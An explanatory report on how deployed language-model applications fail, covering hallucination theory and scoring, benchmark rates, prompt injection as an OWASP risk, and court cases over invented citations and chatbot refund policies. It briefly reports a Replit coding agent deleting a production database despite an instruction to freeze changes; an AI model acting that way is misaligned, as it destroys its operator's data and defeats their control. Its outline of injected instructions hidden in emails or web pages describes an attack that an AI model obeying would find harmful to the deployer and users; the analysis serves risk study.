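# How deployed large language models fail: hallucination, retrieval errors, prompt injection, privacy leakage and insecure code

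## The parts of a language model application and the route from error to loss

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text. It calculates how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, given the text so far, then selects one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Companies build products on these models, such as chat assistants for customers, research tools for lawyers and coding tools. These products fail in a few recurring ways. The model can state a plausible falsehood as fact, which researchers call hallucination. It can answer from the wrong document, or follow instructions that an attacker hid in an email or a web page, which is one form of prompt injection. It can disclose private data. It can also write code with a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit.

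These errors do not cause a loss by themselves. If an assistant invents a returns policy and the customer closes the window without reading it, nobody loses money. Whether an error leads to a loss depends mostly on the software that carries out the model's requests and the people who act on what it writes.

### One request, start to finish

Suppose an online furniture shop has a chat assistant on its website. A customer who bought a £300 chair three weeks ago asks how long she has to return it.

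Her question does not go to the model alone. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the document in which that company sets out how its models should behave, defines a model's input as a list of messages, each with a label for its source. The label is "system" for OpenAI's own messages, "developer" for those of the company that built the application, "user" for the customer, "tool" for the output of other programs and "assistant" for what the model itself wrote earlier. So ahead of the customer's question stand the shop's instructions: be polite, discuss only orders and returns, leave refunds above £500 to staff. (Many engineers call this text the system prompt, whoever wrote it.)

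Next, the shop's software searches its help pages for passages that look relevant to the question and adds those too, so that the model can answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The instructions, question and passages all go into the context window, which is all the text the model gets at once. Providers measure its maximum size in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds the maximum, OpenAI shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed.

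The labels help determine which instruction a model should follow when instructions conflict. In OpenAI's scheme, a developer's instruction outranks a user's, while tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. The scheme describes how the models should behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, attribute the difficulty to natural language, which serves as data, instruction and evidence at once, with no delimiter that separates these as cryptography would. For example, the shop's rules and a stranger's product review both reach the model as text.

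Then the model writes, token by token. If the answer depends on the purchase date, the model can output a tool call instead of a reply. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details, here an order number. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* explains that the model doesn't execute anything itself. The shop's code reads the request, looks up the order and sends the result back to the model along with the conversation so far. The model may then request another tool, perhaps one that issues refunds, and the loop continues until it produces a final reply. An application in which the model uses tools and takes actions like this is called an agent. Some tools only read data, but others send an email or delete a file, and OpenAI warns that these effects can be difficult or impossible to reverse.

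Anthropic's tools for searching the web, fetching web pages and running code are an exception to this division of labour, because they run on Anthropic's own servers. The model can search several times, reading results as it goes, before anything comes back to the shop, so the shop cannot inspect each request before it runs.

### Provider, deployer, user

The provider is the company that makes or serves the model, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that runs an application built on the model, and the customer is the user. Often there is another firm between the provider and the deployer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance, uses the term "downstream developer" for companies such as Cursor and Harvey that build agents on someone else's model. A shop that buys its assistant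 from such a company is still the deployer.

No one in this arrangement sees all of it. Users typically see only the messages meant for them. Developers may not know what system messages OpenAI has inserted, and may not receive the hidden reasoning that some models write before they answer. After an error, a dispute over who caused what therefore starts from partial evidence: the customer's screenshot, whatever logs the shop kept, and the provider's knowledge of how it trained the model.

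First-party loss is damage to the deployer's own data, systems, money or business, while third-party liability is what the deployer or provider owes to others who were harmed. Trout and colleagues cite two cases that show the difference. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, which was a first-party loss for the business that relied on the database. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline incurred third-party liability when it lost the case a passenger brought. One event can cause both. If the furniture shop's assistant leaks customers' addresses, the shop pays investigators and may also owe money to the customers.

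### Where the five failures enter

The Top 10 for LLM Applications is the best-known public catalogue of what goes wrong on this path. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit foundation, published the latest edition in August 2026 with contributions from hundreds of security specialists. The list's categories match the five failures closely enough for a comparison, though not exactly.

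| Failure | Where it enters | Does it need an attacker? | Nearest entry in the OWASP list, with rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model's output, in a reply or in the details of a tool call | No | Misinformation (7) |
| Retrieval error | The search for documents, before the model writes anything | No, though an attacker can plant a document | Vector and embedding weaknesses (9) |
| Prompt injection | Any text in the context window: a message, a document, a tool result | Yes | Prompt injection (1) |
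| Privacy leakage | Training data, retrieved documents, instructions, tool results or logs | No, though attackers also provoke it | Sensitive information disclosure (2); hidden context exposure (8) |
| Insecure code | The model's output, once somebody runs it | Not to create the flaw; usually to exploit it | Improper output handling (10), in part |

The remaining entries are excessive agency (3), supply chain (4), data and model poisoning (5) and unbounded consumption (6). Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires, which makes the other failures more damaging. Unbounded consumption covers attacks that run up the deployer's computing bill.

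OWASP's definition of prompt injection is wider than the usual one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it includes input from legitimate users that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The narrower sense, which requires an attacker whose hostile instructions the model follows, is more useful for working out who caused a loss.

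Privacy leakage has the most entry points, and securing one does little to secure the others. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang therefore want any privacy test to specify where the data is. A model that has memorised nothing from its training can still receive the wrong customer's file from a poorly controlled search. Strict access rules on the search don't help if a programmer has pasted a password into the shop's instructions to the model.

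Insecure code can enter the furniture shop's application during the request, if the model writes the database query that finds the order. It may also have entered months earlier, when the shop's programmers used a coding assistant to build the website.

### From failure to claim

An error becomes a loss in four steps: failure, reliance or action, harm, and claim. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days but the model writes 60, which is the failure. The customer believes it and keeps her £300 chair past day 30, which is reliance. The harm comes on day 40, when the warehouse refuses the return and she is stuck with a chair she doesn't want. She demands that the shop honour what its assistant told her, and when it refuses, she makes a claim.

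When a model has tools, its error can cause a loss without anyone believing what it wrote. For example, it might request a refund of £3,000 when £300 was due, and the shop's software might pay before anyone reads the request. The shop bears that loss itself, and the only claim may be the one it makes to its insurer.

A check can break the chain at any of these links, but the tool call is the easiest to guard because the model only makes a request, which the shop's code can refuse. The model may not follow an instruction in its context window to leave refunds above £500 to staff, but the same limit written into the refund software holds no matter what the model outputs. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call such controls deterministic. Their examples include permissions no wider than the task, fixed formats for tool calls, transaction limits and human approval for irreversible operations. They prefer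 these controls wherever a rule can be stated outside the model, since trained refusals and filters work only some of the time.

A false sentence is harder to stop because software can enforce "no refund above £500" but not "no untrue statements about returns". A reply goes straight to the customer unless the deployer has added a check, such as a program that compares the answer with the policy page or an employee who reads it first. Either check can miss errors. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, point out that a plausible error can get past reviewers and decision-makers even when they all do their jobs properly. Trout and colleagues note that an agent can appear to be working normally while it produces wrong answers, whereas older software more often crashes.

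Later checks limit the damage. Logs and reversible transactions let the shop recover a mistaken refund. If the shop accepts the chair back on day 40, it pays for the error but avoids a lawsuit.

### What the evidence is worth

Evidence about these failures comes from several places, and most of it concerns only part of the chain.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, measure the first step by giving an error rate for a particular model on particular tasks. They don't measure how often real customers ask such questions, whether anyone relies on the answers or how much a mistake costs.

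Disclosed vulnerabilities also belong to the first step. A security researcher who reports one has shown that an attack is possible, often in a test set-up where nobody can be harmed. According to Trout and colleagues, researchers found most of the documented vulnerabilities in AI applications, and attackers had not exploited them at scale. The vulnerabilities are still worth fixing, but an insurer who counted each one as a loss would greatly overestimate losses.

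Incident databases come closer to recording harm, but they mostly cover what journalists noticed. Popchanovska and colleagues drew 9,705 entries from three such databases and represented each entry by a single media article. Where an article reported that a company had responded, they could not confirm that the company did what it announced, or that the response worked. Small losses rarely make the news. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, gives the hypothetical example of an engineer who spends three hours on a critical flaw that a model made up, a loss that no public database is likely to include.

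Trout and colleagues tried to measure incidents relative to usage, much as road deaths are measured per mile driven. They averaged several series on incidents into one index and several on usage into another, setting both to 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index stood at 3.77 and the usage index at 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to 3.77 / 19.26, or about 0.2, a drop of roughly 80%. The rate fell in nearly every recombination of the data they tried, but they admit that its meaning is less clear. The incident index combines reported harms, lawsuits that no court has decided, and accounts that Anthropic banned, some of them before any harm occurred. It also covers only three years and misses incidents that businesses don't disclose.

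The OWASP ranking has a related problem. Practitioners' votes supply three quarters of its weight. The other quarter, new in 2026, comes from 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to Invicti. The votes and incidents sometimes disagree sharply. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, while misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incidents. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, is that security teams fight injection so hard that few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or went unnoticed. The incidents also come from public vulnerability databases, so some are probably flaws that were reported but never exploited.

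Court decisions are the best evidence for the end of the chain, because a judge has examined the facts and decided who owes what. But there are few of them, since many disputes settle out of court and a suit can take years. Filings are also hard to count. Trout and colleagues cite a figure of about 800 AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025, yet their own search of a university litigation database found 173 suits over generative AI from 2023 to 2025. The two figures measure different things, though either could be presented as a count of "AI lawsuits".

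Much of the public information comes from firms with a remedy to sell, so there is a real concern that some of it is sales material. Invicti sells security testing, and security companies sponsor the OWASP project. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has a lead author who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and many co-authors who work for insurers and brokers. These sources often have the best data, and some of what they publish goes against their own interest, such as OWASP's admission that its top-ranked risk hardly appears in the incident record. Invicti interprets the same low figure as a sign that defences are working, which deserves less trust.

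## Why language models state falsehoods

A language model can hallucinate without an attacker or a faulty document. In May 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model then among the best available, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

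*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a two-part explanation. Learning from ordinary text makes some false statements statistically unavoidable at first, and later training leaves many of them in place because the usual tests reward guessing. A revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), added new experiments and tested a remedy.

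### Writing is at least as hard as judging

Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, adjusts the model to give high probability to the text in a very large collection. Nobody labels the sentences true or false. Some of them are false, and models do repeat common misconceptions, but false text can't be the whole explanation, because Kalai and colleagues derive that a model will make errors even if every text in the collection is true.

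The argument links two tasks, writing valid text and judging whether a given text is valid. Plausible texts, which exclude gibberish, fall into two sets, V (valid texts) and E (errors), with sizes |V| and |E|. The training text follows a probability distribution p that gives errors zero probability. The model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E.

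Now set up a judging test. Half the items are valid texts from p, and the other half are random errors from E, all equally likely. Any language model can serve as the judge: count a text as valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. The share of items this procedure gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem is then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

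The last symbol, δ, corrects for a mismatch between the model and its training text. It is the difference between the total probabilities that p̂ and p give to all texts above the cutoff.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts an error, the model writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its 1/(2|E|) share of the test. If the judge rejects valid texts, those texts have twice as much probability in the training text as they have weight in the test. The model must place that much probability, give or take δ, below the cutoff. Valid texts there can account for at most |V|/|E| of it, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest falls on errors.

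A person's birthday that never appears in the training data illustrates the bound. Ignoring leap years and "I don't know" answers, one date is valid and 364 are errors. The model has no information about the birthday, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It is right about all the errors but wrong about the valid half of the test, which makes err_iiv 1/2. No text lies above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%. Spelling, however, follows patterns that a model can learn, so the judge rarely errs and the bound drops to around zero.

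The bound is informative only when δ is small. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it is a search for a better fit to the training text. If the texts above the cutoff had too much or too little probability in total, rescaling their probabilities would improve that fit. Later training can break this calibration, and a model that never hallucinates must lack it. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial case, a program that answers from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. So the theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Vempala (2025), one of the four authors, said in a talk titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

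### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are what the authors call arbitrary facts, because no pattern lets anyone work them out. To estimate how many such facts a model has never seen, they borrow a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the facts in a collection appear exactly once, there are probably many equally obscure ones that the collection missed. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in training, divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

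err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and "min" means the smallest such number across all questions. For birthdays, every question has 364 wrong answers.

According to "Why Language Models Hallucinate", if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model can be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. With 100 million training examples and no calibration error, correction terms of about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points lower this minimum to 18%. With only a million examples, it falls to about 8%. The paper also proves that some calibrated method achieves an error rate close to the share of facts that appear once, so the bound can't be raised by much.

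The theory works better for some kinds of fact than for others. Country capitals appear many times in any large collection of text, and models rarely get them wrong. Models should also get references to books and articles right, because authors and publishers repeat them widely, yet models have often invented references, including citations to court cases. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. That is plausible, but it means the singleton rate doesn't account for one of the most notorious kinds of hallucination.

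The theorem also relies on the simplifying assumptions that each text is wholly valid or wholly wrong, each arbitrary fact has one correct wording, and users' questions follow the same distribution as the training text. The authors expect real conditions to produce more errors, though they don't prove it. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defined a "fact" as anything the source documents contained. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 paper avoids this by separating valid statements from false ones at the start.

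A bigger limitation for deployers is that the theorem concerns pretrained models, while the models that companies sell have gone through further training.

### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training, which includes learning from human ratings and from rewards for good answers, reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining hallucination to how developers score models' answers.

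Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Abstaining, or saying "I don't know" instead of answering, is therefore never the best choice. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Of ten influential benchmarks examined in one study, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which an unhelpful "I don't know" may get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing a hallucination gets 5 or 6.

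Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so they can keep selecting models that guess. This part of the argument is less well supported than the theorem, because the paper proves that guessing maximises the score but doesn't measure how much of any model's hallucination comes from developers pursuing scores. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post published with the paper, concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and it is convenient for a provider to blame evaluations used across the whole field.

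### The alternative rule

Their remedy is to penalise errors more than abstentions. Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1, then give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1−t) for an error. If the model's answer has a probability c of being correct, which is its confidence when it is well calibrated, answering earns on average

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling −ct leaves c > t, so answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds the threshold.

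With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model with a confidence of 0.6 would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. Under the usual scoring, the same guess would score +0.6 on average. At a confidence of 0.8, answering scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 on average, so the model should answer.

A deployer could derive the threshold t from its own costs. Suppose each correct automatic reply saves the furniture shop £5 of staff time, and each wrong one costs it an average of £15 in refunds and complaints. The penalty for a wrong reply is then 15/5 = 3 times the gain from a correct one, so t = 0.75. Benchmark designers cannot know these costs for every user, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary.

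A comparison of two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much the rule matters. OpenAI published results for GPT-5-mini (under the name gpt-5-thinking-mini) and o4-mini in 2025, and Kalai and colleagues ran both models again for the Nature paper.

| Run | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
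| OpenAI, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Kalai and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Kalai and colleagues, 2026 | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Same, with instructions to always answer | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Same, with instructions to always answer | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini in both ordinary runs, but it was also wrong about three times as often. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the 2025 figures give GPT-5-mini −0.56 points per question and o4-mini −2.01, both below the 0 that a program would score by always abstaining.

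The last two rows help explain GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy. When it was instructed to answer everything, the share of questions it attempted rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only about 6 points. Fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses was correct, so its abstentions had been mostly sensible.

### Rates in late 2026

The best current measurement comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark launched in October 2026 by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. It tests factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities, and models may decline to answer. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Each wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1, and answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above a threshold of 0.5.

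In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led at its maximum effort setting, with 79% correct and a net score of 67. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong and gave a partial answer or none to about 9%. Across 86 models, scores on the published questions and on those Artificial Analysis keeps private differed by 0.2 points on average, so leaked questions probably don't explain such results.

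Progress has been quick. On the older question set of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the best net score rose from 33 in April 2026 to 44 by September. The October version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, but the leading model still reached 67.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 has the lowest rate, at 4%. Fable 5.2's figures imply a rate of about 57% (12/21), even though it answers more questions correctly than any other model in the test. A model with little knowledge can get an excellent rate by declining to answer nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and in September a 1-billion-parameter model had the lowest, at 1%.

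People use "hallucination rate" for at least three different fractions, and they can point in opposite directions:

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, 2026 run | Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 21% | about 12% |
| questions the model answered | 57% | about 13% |
| questions it did not get right | 25% | about 57% |

The tests differ, so the columns can't be used to rank the models. For a deployer or an insurer, the middle row is usually the most useful because it gives the chance that an answer is wrong when the model gives one. How much that matters depends on how much harm an error does. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 instead of 1, Fable 5.2's score falls from 67 to about 43. If the penalty is 9, the score falls to about −29, which is below the 0 it would get by never answering. The model might abstain more if it were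 told about the heavier penalty.

### Other reasons the rates differ

A model's measured hallucination rate can vary several-fold with the choice of questions. In 2025 OpenAI tested seven of its models on three sets of open-ended prompts with web browsing off. Rates ranged from 0.8% to 5.9% on LongFact-Concepts and from 3.7% to 37.7% on FActScore, which asks for biographies. Under the singleton argument, biographies should produce more errors because they contain many dates and places that few documents repeat, though other differences between the sets may contribute.

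Some tests measure the percentage of statements that are false, while others measure the percentage of answers that contain at least one false statement. If 2% of a model's statements are false and each answer contains 20 statements, the same model has an error rate of 2% on the first kind of test and about 33% on the second (1 − 0.98²⁰, assuming the errors are independent).

Grading also introduces errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that graders may mark a valid answer wrong because the list of accepted answers omits it. Abstentions are also hard to count. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) compared a grader that judged the content of each reply with one that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. For one model, the first grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the second counted 1%.

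### Would changed scoring be enough?

Kalai and colleagues want each question in the main benchmarks to include the penalty for a wrong answer, because one more specialised hallucination test would have little effect while many others reward guessing. In the Nature paper, they tried this on four then-leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also added a simple safeguard in which each model answered every question twice, compared the two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent.

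On ordinary SimpleQA questions, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to 9%. It also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty for wrong answers, even at zero, where the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining. This supports the claim that scoring can make a known remedy worth adopting.

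The four models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough to follow the stated rule well. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

Moon tested 12 versions of four smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and found worse results. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Even when the prompt supplied the probability that an answer was correct, the threshold had almost no effect on whether the models abstained.

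Training helped only partly. Moon fine-tuned one model to follow stated thresholds, and at a threshold of 0.75 it answered 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that to more than 93%. Moon also tried having the model always produce an answer, which a separate program released only if its estimated probability of being correct exceeded the threshold. This guarantees that a stricter threshold never releases more answers, but the estimate can be wrong. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another at a threshold of 0.75, the system did worse than one that always abstained.

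Moon's results don't refute Kalai and colleagues, who propose that developers build future models under different scoring. Moon mostly tested existing models that weren't built that way, all far smaller than the leading ones. The results do show that a deployer can't just add a sentence about penalties to the model's instructions and assume the model will apply it. A deployer should at least check which questions the model declines, and whether it declines more of them as the stakes rise.

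Some benchmark makers have begun to penalise falsehoods. Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark with the legal AI company Harvey. The current version gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion.

### What search and reasoning change

Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, helps when the answer can be worked out. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes its letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Reasoning cannot produce a birthday the model does not know, although it could help the model recognise that it should abstain.

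Search can supply the missing facts. If a page with the birthday is in the context window, it no longer matters how often the date appeared in training. OpenAI notes that some models now score nearly 100% on SimpleQA, which leaves little room for hallucination on that benchmark. But some questions have no findable answer, and when a search finds nothing, the usual scoring still rewards a guess. Search can also introduce errors in which the answer contradicts the documents supplied. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* separates these faithfulness errors from factuality errors, which contradict the world. It also notes that a wrong answer need not be a guess. A model that has learned a popular misconception may state it with high confidence, and a confidence threshold will not catch that error.

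### The cost of abstaining too often

A model can always reduce its errors by answering fewer questions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small test of 50 items on models that are now old. When instructed to abstain if evidence was missing, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not hallucinate in the test, but both also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

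The loss of correct answers was much larger in Moon's study. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 0.5, the small models answered about 6% of questions correctly on average, compared with about 47% when they had to answer. Abstaining reduced their errors but also removed most of their correct answers.

Benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience do not deduct points for a refusal, but refusals cost a business money. If the furniture shop's assistant declines to say how long a customer has to return a chair, an employee has to tell her. The shop pays for the employee's time whenever the assistant declines, whereas a wrong answer costs it money only when somebody relies on it.

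## Losses from false statements in court filings, customer service and defamation

A hallucination causes a loss when somebody acts on it, as when a lawyer cites an invented precedent in a filing, a passenger buys a ticket because of an invented refund policy, or a customer cancels a contract after reading about an invented lawsuit. Courts have ordered payment in some of these cases, but in others the claimant got nothing, often because nobody had believed the false statement or nobody had lost anything by it.

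### Court filings

*Mata v. Avianca* was the first case of this kind to attract wide attention. Two New York lawyers represented a client who was suing the airline Avianca over a personal injury, and they needed precedents to stop the court from dismissing the claim. They used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions. At least six of the decisions they cited did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had written and presented it as copies of the opinions.

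In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He penalised them partly for failing to check their sources and partly for defending the fake cases after others challenged them.

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began his database of court decisions in April 2025. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, and some in which nobody confirmed the alleged AI use. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported 116 cases from 12 countries that May. By late December there were 712, about 90% of them decided in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The total was 1,455 in mid-May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November,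 when Robert (2026) profiled Charlotin in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

New cases may now be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and he attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. But the recent figures will probably rise, because some decisions take months to reach him. If the quarterly figures go by date of decision, the database now holds 944 cases from before 2026 (2,334 − 1,390), up from 712 at the end of 2025, so he must have added about 230 of them after the year ended. A similar delay could account for much of the apparent fall.

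Most people who file this material have no lawyer. Vaquill, a legal data vendor, downloaded the database in October 2026 and found 1,492 US entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 lawyers. A year earlier, Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* found about the same split, with counts of 160 and 114. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributed 64% of entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee's collection includes suspected and disputed cases, so it isn't a count of proven AI errors.

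Pfefferkorn also looked up the lawyers' 129 law firms and government offices. Half were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. She had no figures for how many briefs each size of firm files, so this does not show that small firms make the mistake more often. It is consistent with *Mata*, where the lawyers turned to ChatGPT because their research budget was limited. Most entries don't name the tool. Of the 117 US lawyer entries that do, Vaquill found about 57 that mention ChatGPT or another GPT model and 30 to 40 that mention a product sold to lawyers. Some of these products search real case law before they answer.

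### What the courts do about it

Sanctions are usually mild. Of the 50 most recent decisions that Charlotin listed in late January 2026, 21 included a warning and only three had a monetary amount listed: $7,000, $500 and 3,000 Israeli shekels. Judges treated lawyers more severely. Sixteen of the 28 people without a lawyer received a warning, compared with 5 of the 22 lawyers, whose other outcomes included referrals to the bar and orders to explain themselves.

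Over the whole period, Vaquill found a dollar figure for 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries. The median was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case in which lawyers deleted the fake precedents from a filing but kept the legal claims attached to them. The court called this a coverup. These figures combine penalties with orders to pay an opponent's legal fees.

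Lawyers who are candid about their errors seem to receive lighter sanctions. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have faced a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), another appeals court made a similar remark when it fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Courts can also excuse lawyers who innocently relied on a faulty source. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a court refused to sanction a lawyer whose non-existent citation came from the research service Bloomberg Law, because the mistake was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

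The amounts in the database leave out some of the worst consequences. Among the January decisions, an Israeli court denied legal costs to a party that had won its case, and a Texas court received a recommendation to permanently dismiss a woman's claim. Neither entry lists a sum. Opposing lawyers also spend hours looking for cases that don't exist, and they recover the cost of that time only if the judge orders it. In a recent insurance dispute, a federal judge barred a lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay the other side up to $10,000 for three filings with false citations (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).

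Nobody knows how often a filing contains an invented citation. Charlotin can count only those that a judge noticed and wrote about. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a guide from a legal software company, divides the roughly 40 million US cases filed since the start of 2023 by about 955 documented US hallucination cases and gets one in 41,000. According to the guide, the true number is almost certainly higher, since some false citations go unnoticed. The 40 million also includes cases in which nobody used AI, so a useful rate would need the number of AI-assisted filings, which no public source has.

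Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". He sells a tool that checks references for hallucinations, so saying this goes against his own interest.

### Customer service

Unlike lawyers, who have a professional duty to check what they file, customers usually don't have to check what a company tells them, and this decided the outcome of *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

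Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought flights to Toronto and back at full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but would not pay the difference.

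In February 2024 a small-claims body in British Columbia decided the case, which it published as the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. (Two additions in the decision are each C$10 out. Done correctly, the damages come to C$670.88.)

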